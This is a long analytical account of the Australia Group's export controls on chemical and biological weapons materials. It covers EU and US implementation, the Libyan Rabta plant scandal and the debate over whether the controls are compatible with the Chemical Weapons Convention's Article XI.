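Because the Group's text requires awareness, a sales manager who finds an order odd but does not know of a weapons programme has no duty to report it. Some governments also require exporters to act on suspicion. A notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists such national measures, and in both Flanders and Wallonia an exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item as soon as it has "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use. The Flemish firm would therefore have to seek authorisation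 on a suspicion that a firm elsewhere could lawfully ignore.

When the participants adopted the catch-all in 2002, they announced that no export control regime had put one in its public guidelines before. It was then in a separate part of the text that applied only to participants. By 2015 it had moved into the main guidelines, so a state outside the Group that chooses to follow them now also adopts the catch-all.

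The catch-all control is weaker than the list in one important respect, because the no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals. If the Flemish authorities block the fermenter's export and the trading company turns to Canada, Canadian officials have no duty to consult anyone. Participants are only "encouraged" to tell one another about such refusals. This may be because the refusals often depend on secret intelligence about one buyer, or because "essentially identical" is hard to apply to goods that nobody has defined. A buyer refused unlisted goods in one country can therefore still try another, as in 1984.

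The catch-all also works only if the authorities or the seller already have information about an unlisted item's purpose. Without it, an unlisted fermenter can be exported without a licence. The exporter of a listed item has to apply for one whoever the buyer is, so the list covers orders from unknown companies too.

### Who decides

Like the Group itself, the guidelines create no legal obligations. They begin "The Government of xxx has, after careful consideration", so each state that adopts them fills in its own name and declares its own policy. They leave every decision on a transfer to the government's "sole and sovereign judgment".

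If Belgium had approved the thiodiglycol order against the advice of every other participant, ignoring the guidelines would not in itself have broken any treaty. The approval might have broken the CWC, which forbids its parties to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, but only if the evidence against the buyer had been much stronger than in this example.

The Group has more influence over a state before it joins than afterwards, because an applicant's controls must already cover every item on the common lists, according to a WTO publication.

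Governments also use their discretion to make trade easier. Under the guidelines, they may speed up licensing for destinations with "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials. The EU's standing authorisation, EU001, covers eligible shipments to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, according to the National Law Review. An exporter that meets its conditions generally needs no individual licence for the items it covers. All nine countries belong to the Group, but membership alone is evidently not enough, since Argentina, India, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine also belong and are not included.

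Licensing on this scale still allows a great deal of trade. EU member states authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3 per cent of the EU's goods exports to the rest of the world, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). That total covers all dual-use items, including electronics and aerospace goods, so it does not show how much the Group's controls hinder chemical trade.

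### From a Group decision to European law

A new entry usually starts with national experts, who discuss technical developments in one of the Group's working bodies. Licensing officials consider the proposals in another, the Implementation Meeting. Brockmann notes that the Implementation Meeting also decides by consensus and its decisions on the lists do not usually go to the plenary for approval. Between meetings, participants can use a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

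Each participant then has to write the new entry into its own rules. The EU does most of this work for its 27 member states through a single list of dual-use items, Annex I to its 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, which applies in all of them. National authorities still handle licence applications.

The European Commission updates Annex I about once a year through a delegated act, a regulation it can adopt without a full legislative procedure. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, then have two months to object, and either can extend this period by two months. If neither objects, the EU publishes the act and it takes effect. The 2025 update was *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003*.

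The Commission may use its amendment power only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in a treaty or an export control arrangement, though the EU has recently used this power for some chip controls that lacked consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia. Governments also discuss the Group's proposals among themselves beforehand. The Austrian Parliament's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2026) includes a January 2026 technical assessment of Australia Group proposals. The Group met in Prague that month.

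Some countries outside the EU also use the EU list. Norway, itself an Australia Group participant, uses it as List II of its export control regulation and updates List II after the EU updates its own list, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026).

### The synthesizer threshold

A nucleic acid synthesizer is a machine that builds chains of DNA or RNA from their chemical units, called bases. Laboratories use them in ordinary research, but they concern the Group because someone with the right sequence data might make a dangerous gene without acquiring the organism it comes from.

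The Australia Group's earlier entry covered partly or fully automated machines designed to make continuous chains longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent in a single run. The current entry covers those designed to make chains longer than 500 bases, whatever their error rate.

The threshold therefore depends on the length of chain the machine is designed to produce, not on how much DNA it makes, how fast it works or which sequences the buyer has in mind. A university that wants to make only short, harmless chains still needs a licence for a machine that can exceed 500 bases. The new test is stricter because it also covers machines with a shorter maximum chain length and machines that make too many errors to have met the old definition. It is probably easier to apply, because exporters and officials no longer have to agree on how to measure an error rate.

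Length is still a rough measure of danger. Brockmann points out that export controls on emerging technology are hard to write while the characteristics that might define a control are still changing quickly. A length threshold that separates specialised machines from common ones may do so for only a few years. If the threshold is too low, officials spend their time reviewing routine laboratory purchases. The list of pathogens and toxins provides a second control, because a seller may need a licence to export the genetic material itself, whatever machine made it.

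The new threshold is in the Group's equipment list of 1 October 2025. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* confirms that the EU's 2026 update implements decisions the Group took in 2025. The Commission adopted that update on 14 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EU published it on 19 November and it took effect the next day. The new rule therefore took effect in the EU more than 13 months after the date of the Group's revised list. Scrutiny by the Parliament and the Council took only about two of those months, and most of the delay came from the annual cycle of updates.

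The United States does not seem to have made the change yet. Its latest rule carrying out Group decisions appears to be *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024), which the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued on 23 December 2024, before the Group lowered the threshold. That rule added peptide synthesizers, dipropylamine and the toxin neosaxitoxin to the American list. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adopts New Chem/Bio Controls, Finalizes Automated Peptide Synthesizers Rule* (2024) traces the rule's contents to meetings in 2023 and 2024, so the United States took about a year or more to carry out some of the decisions.

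The American government can move much faster. In May 2021 the Group's participants discussed a control on software for these synthesizers, and they finalised it by the silence procedure on 6 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security put it into American law two months later, on 5 October. The Bureau had identified the software as an emerging technology to consider for control before the Group decided, so much of the preparation was probably complete.

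Until every participant has adopted the 500-base threshold, exporters of the same machine will face different rules in different countries, much as exporters of 2-chloroethanol did in April 1984. A government that has not yet changed its list can still use its catch-all control to stop a particular sale, but only if it has reason for concern about the buyer.

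## Libya's Rabta plant and the control of equipment

For more than six years after the Brussels meeting, the Australia Group had common controls on chemicals but none on the equipment for turning them into weapons. During that time, firms from several participating states helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant near Rabta, south of Tripoli.

### The plant and its suppliers

The Rabta complex consisted of a plant for chemical agents, a munitions store and a steel mill, with Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles to defend it, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. Libya said the chemical plant, known as Pharma 150, would make medicines. By February 1989, West Germany's government had concluded that the plant was meant for chemical weapons from the start.

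Imhausen-Chemie, a company in the south-western German town of Lahr, had the central role. According to Time's *West Germany the Wages of Death*, its head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, took on a $150 million contract in 1984 and made $12 million from it. His orders came from Ishan Barbouti, a businessman who appeared to be close to the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Zanders (1990), in *Chemical Weapons Proliferation*, dates the contracts between the two men's companies to 1986 and notes that both were then struggling to survive.

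Salzgitter Industriebau, owned by the West German state, drew up plans for the plant. Toshiba of Japan supplied a power station, believing that Libya was building a desalination plant. An East German enterprise sent steel structures, and a Florida company made the computer. Some German suppliers said they had thought their goods were for Hong Kong. A trading company in Antwerp is believed to have shipped building materials and chemicals. West Germany, Japan, Belgium and the United States all participated in the Group.

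### Warnings in Bonn

The fullest record of what West German officials knew is the federal government's report to parliament of 15 February 1989 (Bundesregierung 1989). Its account starts in April 1980, when the foreign intelligence service, the BND, reported that unnamed East and West German experts were helping Libya develop a chemical weapons plant.

In July 1985 the embassy in Moscow passed on a tip that named Imhausen, mentioned a state-owned German company and suggested that a pharmaceutical project in Hong Kong was really for Libya. Officials checked whether Imhausen had applied for any export licences. It had not, the BND had no further information, and the inquiry ended. The check could not have cleared Imhausen, because a firm hiding its exports would not have applied for licences.

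The BND's record also gave officials some reason for doubt. For five years it had reported a mustard gas plant at another Libyan site, Abu Kammash, and in October 1988 it withdrew the claim. Zanders wonders whether that mistake made the West German government slower to act on Rabta.

On 18 May 1988 the American embassy gave the foreign ministry a note that named Imhausen as a supplier. The finance ministry decided against auditing the firm because the note did not specify the goods. Chancellor Helmut Kohl received his first full briefing in October. On 15 November, in Washington, Secretary of State George Shultz and the director of the CIA told him what the United States knew, and he promised a rapid inquiry and tighter laws if they were needed. Customs investigators still found nothing they could take to a prosecutor. To protect its sources, the BND would not let a court use its information.

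### Exposure and denial

The New York Times put the story on its front page on 1 January 1989. Three days earlier, the West German finance ministry had finally ordered an audit of Imhausen. According to the government, it did so because press reports were about to appear, which left covert inquiries little chance of success.

The West German government at first denied that the country's firms were involved. On 5 January the auditors finished the first part of their work and reported no sign of illegal exports. Less than a week later, government sources said they had evidence that the American allegations were "not groundless", according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Germans Confirm They Helped Libya*. Prosecutors in Offenburg opened a formal investigation on 13 January.

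In *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, Senator Jesse Helms (1989) counted 24 BND reports on Libya's chemical weapons activity before the story broke. He argued that German officials knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. His summary of the German report overstates the case by dating the tip from Moscow to 1984, a year too early, and omitting a January 1988 BND assessment that no West German firm had helped build the plant. But the West German government conceded that the authorities could probably have acted sooner with better information sharing.

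### What the courts found

Police arrested Hippenstiel-Imhausen in May 1989, and a Mannheim court sentenced him to five years in prison in June 1990. The judge set three years, the maximum, for breaking export law and four for tax evasion, then reduced the total because the defendant had shown remorse, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Time reports that he admitted realising early on that the plant was for nerve gas, but JTA's *West German Gets Five Year Sentence for Helping Libya with Chemical Plant* reports that he would not say whether he knew.

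In October 1991 three more Imhausen men received sentences of 10 to 16 months, one of them suspended, and prosecutors had 12 other cases pending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*. Belgian police arrested two men for fraud and forgery but could not charge them over the shipments.

Even these results were unusual. Zanders found only one firm convicted in any participating state between 1984 and March 1990. The firm, a small Dutch trading company called Melchemie, had shipped controlled chemicals to Iraq and paid a fine of 100,000 guilders.

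### What the controls missed

Until December 1988, the Group's core list, which all participants had agreed to control, contained eight chemicals. Governments also circulated a longer warning list to industry so that firms would report suspicious orders. Imhausen manufactured nothing on either list, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag. It was selling the design and construction of a plant, and the Group had no common rule for such sales.

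From August 1984, West German law required a licence to export chemical plant, or parts of it, "suited" to making mustard gas and other highly toxic compounds. Before then the rule had applied only to equipment specially designed for making poison agents. But the law did not require a licence for know-how, and a German engineer who helped build a chemical weapons plant abroad committed no crime. When the auditors finished in January 1989, the main sale they had found was of technical know-how, which needed no licence, to a company in Hong Kong for 32.4 million marks.

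The court later convicted Hippenstiel-Imhausen of exporting equipment and chemicals as well, so the auditors had missed sales that existing law already covered. A longer control list would not have fixed this failure of enforcement. The West German licensing office had about 80 staff for some 80,000 applications a year, and the country exported around 15 million consignments.

Chemicals reached Libya too. The papers that German customs seized included a telex about a delivery from Hong Kong to Libya of thiodiglycol, the mustard gas precursor on the Group's core list. Belgium required no licence for listed chemicals that only passed through its ports, and its customs officers physically checked at most 2 per cent of shipments. Some Belgian officials did not know what was on their own country's list. When a member of the European Parliament asked in 1986 about controls on "T.D.G.", meaning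 thiodiglycol, the economics minister replied that the letters stood for another chemical, which needed no licence.

### The repairs, in order

Measured from 1 January 1989, governments closed these gaps at very different speeds:

| Measure | Date | Time after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| European Community adopts a regulation on exports of certain chemicals | 20 February 1989 | 7 weeks |
| First changes to West German export rules take effect | 1 April 1989 | 3 months |
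| Group agrees that participants will notify one another of refused licences | May 1989 | 4 months |
| Group adopts a warning list of equipment | December 1989 | 11 months |
| Belgium requires licences for listed chemicals in transit | 20 December 1989 | nearly 12 months |
| United States controls exports of chemical weapons equipment worldwide | March 1991 | 26 months |
| Group drafts a common list of equipment to control | May 1991 | almost 29 months |
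| Group adopts export controls on equipment | December 1991 | 35 months |
| Group puts a catch-all control in its guidelines | June 2002 | more than 13 years |

Kohl's government sent parliament its main proposals with the February report. It wanted to require licences for more chemicals and for equipment usable in making biological weapons, and to apply the rules to almost every destination instead of a few sensitive countries. Anyone who helped produce chemical or biological weapons would face between two and fifteen years in prison. The existing maximum for export offences was three years.

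The West German government made the simpler changes quickly, and in October 1989 it added 17 chemicals to those that needed a licence. The bill containing heavier penalties and a general ban on working on such weapons abroad missed the government's own deadline of 1 January 1990 and was still not law in March. Zanders reports that critics blamed the delay on Kohl's own parties, which also wanted shorter prison sentences. In the meantime West Germany had forbidden its citizens to work at Rabta, but that ban did not cover other plants.

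The warning list of December 1989 named equipment orders for companies to look out for, but it did not require anyone to apply for a licence. Participants took two more years to agree on a licensing requirement. Even then they had to change their own laws, and McCormack, drawing on a paper from January 1992, reported only that some of them had legislated on equipment and technology. Most of the dates given here for the Group come from a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

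Rabta was a strong argument for controlling equipment. When American and German officials compared their findings in January 1989, they agreed that Libya could neither finish the plant nor repair damage to it without foreign help. A state without much chemical industry depends on outsiders throughout construction, which gives supplier governments several chances to refuse exports. Once the plant is running, the state may need only chemicals, which it can look for in many more places.

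Rabta was only part of the reason the participants acted in 1991. By then Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost the Gulf War, and the chemical plants that foreign contractors had built in Iraq were a larger worry than Libya's. GAO (1991), a report by the auditing office of the US Congress, traces the American controls of March 1991 to the National Security Council's decision the previous December that the United States should take the lead in expanding controls on precursors. Two months after those controls came in, the other participants agreed in principle to control equipment as well.

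Rabta's link to the catch-all control is weaker still. The plant used ordinary building materials and cooling equipment, which showed why governments might need the power to stop exports of unlisted items. But when participants added that power to the Group's guidelines in 2002, they stressed the danger from terrorist groups, according to their press release quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002).

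### Did the Group learn, or did others push it?

Brockmann wrote in 2025 that the exposure of Rabta led to a significant strengthening of export controls. On a favourable reading, the Group learned quickly, since within a year it had a system for reporting refusals and a warning list of equipment. Its participants had already discussed an equipment warning list in April 1988, before the scandal. According to a British record in NonproArchive's *Pages 14-15 from FCO 8-6807* (2023), which probably describes that meeting, industry had reacted favourably to the idea, and the United States and Britain would revise the draft.

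The events of that April also count against the Group. According to the German federal government, delegations at the meeting named Japanese firms as suppliers of the Libyan plant, but no German ones. Four weeks later the American embassy named Imhausen directly to Bonn. According to the British record, the main problem was the lack of information exchange. Sharing intelligence about buyers and suppliers was one of the main reasons for holding the meetings, but in the Rabta case it failed when it could have helped most.

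The German record fits better with the critics' view that the participants' own industries were the problem and that American intelligence and embarrassment forced the change. Kohl began talking about new laws within days of the briefing in Washington, six weeks before the public knew. Private warnings did not move the finance ministry, which sent in auditors only when it expected newspapers to report on Imhausen. As the bill stalled, the United States kept up the pressure by refusing to relax some of its Cold War restrictions on high-technology trade. Zanders suspects that it also released new intelligence about Rabta in March 1990 to add to that pressure.

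The criticism does not apply to the whole West German chemical industry, however. Its trade association supported the controls, and Zanders judged that the large companies generally followed the Group's recommendations. Imhausen was a smaller firm in financial trouble. Salzgitter's involvement was more awkward for Bonn because the state owned the company.

The United States could also use the Group to act on its intelligence. In a case reported in early 1990, a Dutch subsidiary of a British firm was going to build a pesticide plant in Iran that would have processed a key precursor of the nerve agent VX. The United States lobbied within the Group, and the Dutch government blocked the sale on condition that its role stayed confidential. Swiss and Italian firms then pulled out of talks with Iran under American pressure. This happened almost two years before the equipment controls, so participants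 could stop a sale without a common list when one had good information and another was willing to act on it.

On this record, the Group deserves little credit for exposing Rabta or for the German reforms. It deserves more for later extending equipment controls to participants that had no scandal of their own, but that took three years, which is fast only compared with treaty negotiations.

In March 1990 American officials said that Libya had begun making small quantities of mustard gas and nerve agents at the Rabta plant. The BND accepted the claim about mustard gas but rejected the one about nerve agents, and said that makeshift methods had badly corroded the equipment.

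The reforms did not end Libya's purchases. In 1996, German members of parliament asked about allegations that three Germans had delivered industrial control systems to Libya between 1990 and 1993, possibly for a second plant in tunnels at Tarhuna (Bundesregierung, *Verhalten der Sicherheitsbehörden zum Export deutscher Komponenten für eine Giftgasanlage nach Libyen*, 1996). A company in Bombay also supplied equipment for a Libyan chemical weapons plant, at a time when India was outside the Group. The Mail & Guardian reported the conviction of a man named Berger, who had watched Indian engineers install this equipment in 1994.

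## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the promise of August 1992

The Group's participants adopted controls on equipment in December 1991, when the negotiators in Geneva were about to begin their last year of work on the CWC. The treaty would oblige developing states to declare their chemical plants and admit foreign inspectors, and many of them wanted something in return. They argued that if inspectors could confirm that a factory made pesticide or ink, suppliers would no longer have a reason to restrict what it could buy.

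The argument had some force. Participants had begun controlling exports when nobody could inspect an Iraqi or Libyan plant. The CWC would give inspectors regular access to declared plants, and Article IX would allow any party to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another party. But suppliers could reply that a state determined to cheat would not declare the plant. They might also hold intelligence strong enough to justify refusing a licence but too sensitive to share with an international body.

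### Australia's work on both lists

Australia chaired the Group and was also trying to broker the treaty. In March 1992 its foreign minister, Gareth Evans, presented the Conference on Disarmament with a complete draft that offered compromises on the unresolved questions. In response, 23 members made plenary statements.

Robert Mathews, the defence scientist credited with the Group's first list, advised the Australian delegation in Geneva and worked on the treaty's technical annexes, including the schedules of chemicals. The OPCW gave him one of its first two Hague Awards in 2014. He is the clearest personal link between the Group and the treaty, although it is hard to separate what the Group contributed from what Australia would have contributed anyway.

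The two sets of lists overlap a great deal but have different effects. The Group's list only triggers export licensing, whereas listing a chemical in the schedules can also require factories in every country in the treaty to declare their production and admit inspectors. This gave negotiators a reason to keep very common industrial chemicals out of the schedules, which probably helps explain why the Group controls sodium cyanide even though it is unscheduled. Critics later cited such differences as evidence that suppliers were going beyond the treaty.

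### The words of the pledge

On 6 August 1992 Paul O'Sullivan, the Australian ambassador and president of the Conference at the time, made a statement for 22 participants in the Group. The Conference on Disarmament (1992) published it as document CD/1164. He described the Group's meetings as consultations "initiated in the absence of any global agreement on this subject". The subject had come up in the talks on Article XI, which covers chemical trade, and he wanted to address some of the concerns other delegations had raised.

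The 22 states pledged to comply fully with Article XI and to be among the treaty's original signatories. They then made a promise about their own controls, and governments have argued about its wording ever since.

| Words of the pledge | What the 22 states promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| They "undertake to review" their measures against the spread of chemicals and equipment for weapons | To look at their controls again | The date, the procedure and whether to publish the result |
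| "in the light of the implementation of the Convention" | To take account of how the treaty worked in practice | How much experience would be enough |
| "with the aim of removing such measures" | To work towards removal | Whether removal would follow |
| "for the benefit of States Parties to the Convention" | To relax controls for parties | Nothing; controls on non-parties could stay |
| "acting in full compliance with their obligations under the Convention" | To relax them for parties that kept the rules | Who would decide whether a party was keeping them |

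The same statement urged future parties to exercise "the greatest vigilance" so that trade would not help "certain proliferators". The participants were therefore already reserving the right to treat some countries differently.

The pledge is not part of the treaty, but it may still have legal weight. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held that a government's public declaration can bind it if the government meant to be bound. The pledge uses the word "undertake", which treaty drafters use for obligations. But the 22 states described removal as an aim, so the most a court could easily draw from the text is a duty to carry out the review in good faith.

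### How the critics responded

The treaty's text was nearly final by the time O'Sullivan spoke. The chairman of the negotiations, the German ambassador Adolf von Wagner, had put forward a complete draft, and delegations were saying whether they could accept it. The record of that day's meeting, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992), shows that some were unwilling to reopen it. Chile accepted the draft although it thought Latin America had too few seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. Its ambassador warned that breaking up the package of compromises might postpone the treaty indefinitely.

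Canada's ambassador, Gerald Shannon, was also ready to accept the whole text, though he called it far from ideal. He reported that some states still wanted amendments. Most of these were in two working papers, and Cuba and Peru had suggested others. In his view, most of the amendments repeated old positions that had failed to win support and would further weaken an inspection system that was already very diluted.

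A separate statement suited this situation because it gave developing states an answer on export controls without changing the treaty text, which would have invited other states to reopen their own grievances. It also let the participants avoid a binding deadline.

India, Iran and Pakistan, three of the Group's most persistent critics, all belonged to the Conference on Disarmament. The Conference took decisions by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the text. In early September, The Independent carried a Reuter report that the Conference had approved the treaty despite a last-minute Iranian threat to veto it. Iran was therefore still dissatisfied four weeks after the pledge, though possibly not about trade.

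India and Pakistan signed a chemical weapons agreement of their own on 19 August, thirteen days after O'Sullivan's statement. They declared in the preamble to the *India-Pakistan Agreement on Chemical Weapons* (1992) that a complete ban would contribute to the security of all states. Each had an interest in a ban that covered the other. Iran had suffered more from chemical weapons than any other country in the Conference.

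None of the three used its veto. The pledge was clearly meant to make it easier for them to hold back, and it may have done so, but they had strong reasons of their own to want the treaty. No one has shown that the treaty would have failed without the pledge.

### What the treaty requires of traders

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party "never under any circumstances" to assist, encourage or induce anyone, "in any way", to do what the treaty forbids. A government that knowingly lets a firm supply a chemical weapons programme breaks this rule even if the treaty's schedules don't list the goods.

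Article VI gives each party the right to produce, acquire, transfer and use toxic chemicals and their precursors for permitted purposes. It also requires each party to "adopt the necessary measures" to ensure that all toxic chemicals and precursors are transferred only for those purposes. Under Article II's definition, even an ordinary industrial chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

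The annex on verification adds specific rules for the scheduled chemicals:

| Chemical | Sale to another party | Sale to a state outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, mainly agents with little or no peaceful use | Only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with advance notice to the OPCW | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2, for example thiodiglycol | No special restriction | End-use certificate until April 2000, forbidden since then |
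| Schedule 3, for example triethanolamine | No special restriction | End-use certificate |
| Unscheduled chemicals, for example sodium cyanide | Only the general duties in Articles I and VI | Only the general duties in Articles I and VI |

An end-use certificate is an assurance from the buyer's government that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred to anyone else. These rules now affect few countries, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

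Article XI protects trade among the parties, who undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and technical information for permitted purposes. They may not maintain restrictions among themselves that hamper peaceful chemical trade if those restrictions are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". They also may not use the treaty as grounds for measures it neither provides for nor permits, and they must review their existing trade regulations to make them consistent with its object and purpose.

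### The case that the controls breach Article XI

Critics can argue that the Group's controls upset the way the annex treats different buyers. The negotiators considered trade controls in detail, and they aimed the restrictions on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at states outside the treaty so that staying out would put a state at a disadvantage. For example, the treaty requires an end-use certificate for the sale of triethanolamine, which is used in detergents and cosmetics, to a state that has refused to join. A participant in the Group ordinarily requires its exporters to get a licence even when the buyer is in a state that has joined and admits inspectors, which is stricter than the treaty's rule for non-parties.

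The wording of Article XI also helps the critics. The forbidden restrictions include "those in any international agreements", a phrase that fits an arrangement such as the Group better than ordinary national law. The participants might answer that they have made only a political commitment, but this would be a weak defence, because the article covers "any restrictions" and every participant puts the controls into national law.

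Participants also justify the controls as a way of carrying out the CWC. To a critic, Article XI forbids exactly this justification, because the treaty mentions neither a common list of 91 precursors nor a pledge not to undercut another supplier's refusal. Under the treaty's own procedure, a party with suspicions can ask for clarification, then for a challenge inspection, and the Conference of the States Parties can suspend the rights of a state that breaks the rules. When a licensing officer refuses a sale, the buyer gets none of these steps. No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so suppliers have apparently preferred quiet refusals to a procedure that would require them to show some of their evidence.

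Finally, the critics can point out that 22 states pledged to aim at removing these controls, which would be odd if the treaty required them.

This argument depends on reading "incompatible" broadly. Article XI forbids only those restrictions on peaceful trade among parties that are incompatible with the treaty's obligations. If a licence requirement is a way of meeting those obligations, it is allowed, however much paperwork it causes. The argument from the annex also relies on an inference. Where the negotiators wrote no special rule for sales between parties, they may have meant to leave such sales free, or they may have thought the general duty in Article VI was enough and left each government to decide how to meet it.

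### The case that the controls carry out Articles I and VI

The participants defend licensing as an effective way to meet the duties in Articles I and VI, an argument the Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* sets out briefly. A government cannot ensure that precursors are transferred only for permitted purposes unless it knows who is buying them. Without a licence requirement, it would usually learn of a bad sale only after the goods had left, as West Germany did with Imhausen.

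These duties apply to dealings with other parties to the treaty as well as with non-members. Article I forbids assistance to "anyone", which includes a party that is cheating. The undertakings on trade in Article XI begin "Subject to the provisions of this Convention", so a party cannot use them to avoid the ban on assistance.

Joining a treaty also does not prove that a state is obeying it. Iraq had belonged to the Geneva Protocol for half a century when it attacked Iran with mustard gas. India and Pakistan repeated in their agreement of August 1992 that neither possessed chemical weapons, but in 1997 India declared a stockpile to the OPCW. An exporter's government that had believed the 1992 statement would have been wrong. But India's case also supports the critics, because the stockpile came to light through the Chemical Weapons Convention's own system of declarations.

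The defence gained support in April 2004, when Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to have effective controls on exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction. This made it harder for critics to claim that export controls were illegitimate in themselves. However, the resolution does not require states to use the Group's lists, and it expressly leaves unchanged the rights and obligations of parties to the CWC.

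The weak point in the participants' argument is the word "necessary" in Article VI. They have to show that a licence is necessary for each listed export, including routine sales to states with long records of successful inspections. A critic can reply that notification or an end-use certificate would often be enough, since the treaty accepts a certificate for Schedule 3 sales to states outside it. The reach of the duty is also uncertain. Article VI applies to activities in a party's territory or under its jurisdiction or control. That plainly includes exporting, but lawyers can disagree about how much responsibility the exporting state has for what a buyer does with the goods a year later.

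Article I raises a similar difficulty. Assisting a weapons programme probably means knowing about it, or at least deliberately ignoring signs of it. Under the Group's guidelines, governments should refuse exports where there is a significant risk of diversion, which is a much lower standard. Such caution may be sensible, but it is hard to say that Article I requires it.

On balance, the treaty's text supports requiring licences more clearly than it supports every refusal. If an official asks an ink maker a few questions and then approves the sale, it would be difficult to show a breach of Article XI. Repeatedly refusing sales to firms in a state party would be much harder to defend if nobody had produced evidence against that state. Participants publish no figures for refusals by country, so outsiders cannot tell which of these cases is closer to actual practice.

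### From stop-gap to essential measure

In December 1992, four months after O'Sullivan's statement and a month before the treaty opened for signature, the participants agreed that the Group had a "continuing and important role", according to the Australia Group (1993). At their next meeting, in June 1993, they consolidated the control lists and finished a package of controls on biological agents and equipment. They also clarified how each would respect the others' refusals, and appealed to all countries to adopt comparable controls.

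In the first ten months after the pledge, the participants made their controls more thorough and tried to spread them. This did not break the pledge, because they had promised to review the controls in the light of the treaty's implementation, and the treaty would not be in force for almost four more years.

*The Australia Group and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a September 1993 editorial in the specialist journal *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, argued that the participants should now agree on procedures for the review they had promised. It said that, compared with the treaty, the Group "was created as only a stop-gap". It recommended that participants share their licensing experience with the officials setting up the OPCW, because the treaty itself required controls on some exports. But it warned that the Group would look discriminatory, even to states in full compliance, because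 its members were mostly Western.

The editorial made ending the controls on peaceful trade conditional on the treaty first creating enough confidence that "none of its states parties is seeking chemical weapons". After that, effective surveillance of trade would be sufficient. This is a harder test than the one in the pledge, in which the participants had spoken of relaxing controls for each state that complied. Under the editorial's test, a single suspected cheat might keep the stop-gap controls in place for everybody, possibly for a very long time.

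When the participants met in Paris at the end of 1994, they reaffirmed the August 1992 statement by name. But the Australia Group (1994) also maintained that its participants' licensing policies fulfilled Article I and were consistent with Article XI, because the policies aimed only to prevent help to banned activities. It said that some countries, which it did not name, still had active chemical and biological weapons programmes, and that neglecting export controls in such circumstances would amount to "tacit support" for making the weapons.

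That last argument does not justify controls on every country. Programmes in countries that stayed outside the treaty would be a reason to control sales to those countries, which the pledge had never covered. Programmes in countries that had signed would be a better reason for caution, but in 1994 the treaty was not yet in force and only five of the participants themselves had ratified it.

In October 1996, when the treaty was about to enter into force, the participants issued two statements, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *ACDA Fact Sheets* (1996). They welcomed the treaty as a historic watershed and repeated their earlier support for it, this time without mentioning the pledge. They called effective export controls "an essential practical means of fulfilling obligations" under the CWC and the BWC. They scheduled their next meeting for October 1997, which turned out to be six months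 after the treaty took effect.

The justification for the controls had thus changed in four years. O'Sullivan had told the Conference that suppliers began coordinating because there was no global agreement, which implied that an agreement might make the coordination unnecessary. In 1996 the participants argued that they needed the controls to keep the agreement. On that view, they had no reason to seek an end date for the controls.

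The participants had some practical experience to support the change. A new party to the CWC had to set up a national authority, collect end-use certificates and, within three years, stop all trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties. The participants already had licensing offices, trained customs officers and chemical companies used to filling in the forms. In their 1996 statement they described this experience as especially valuable in preparing for the treaty. They were praising their own work, but a government with no licensing system would plainly have had more work to do.

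The Group's members also helped to bring the treaty into force, supplying 25 of the 65 ratifications it needed. By mid-October 1996, 24 of the 30 member countries had ratified it, and Hungary, which had joined the Group in 1993, provided the 65th ratification at the end of the month. The United States, the member with the largest stock of chemical weapons, ratified only in April 1997, a few days before the treaty entered into force.

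### Whether any control was lifted

The participants have not taken any precursor off their common list for the benefit of states that comply with the CWC. All the chemicals they controlled when they wrote the 1996 statements are still on the list, which has grown since. In 2002, after the treaty had entered into force, they also adopted the guidelines and catch-all control.

The group's members can claim to have kept part of the promise. In 1994 and again in 1996, they reported that each country was taking steps to make its regulations consistent with the treaty. This may have been the review they had promised, but they published no findings from it. They can also argue that a state complying with the treaty would gain nothing if the export controls were removed, because the guidelines tell officials to refuse a licence only over concerns about weapons.

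This second defence is hard to reconcile with the 1992 text. The participants knew then that most applications succeeded, but they promised to aim at removing the measures themselves. A buyer in a complying state still has to wait for a decision, provide assurances and risk an unexplained refusal.

In 1992 the participants offered to relax controls for states that complied with the CWC. In practice compliance has not been enough, and they have relaxed controls mostly for states they trust on other grounds. The EU's standing authorisation, for instance, covers only countries in the Group, and 151 parties to the CWC are not members.

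### The dispute at the OPCW

After 1997, critics moved the argument to the OPCW, where Article XI became a regular subject at the yearly Conference of the States Parties. The Non-Aligned Movement still calls for the removal of restrictions it considers discriminatory. Western governments have generally preferred to talk about technical assistance.

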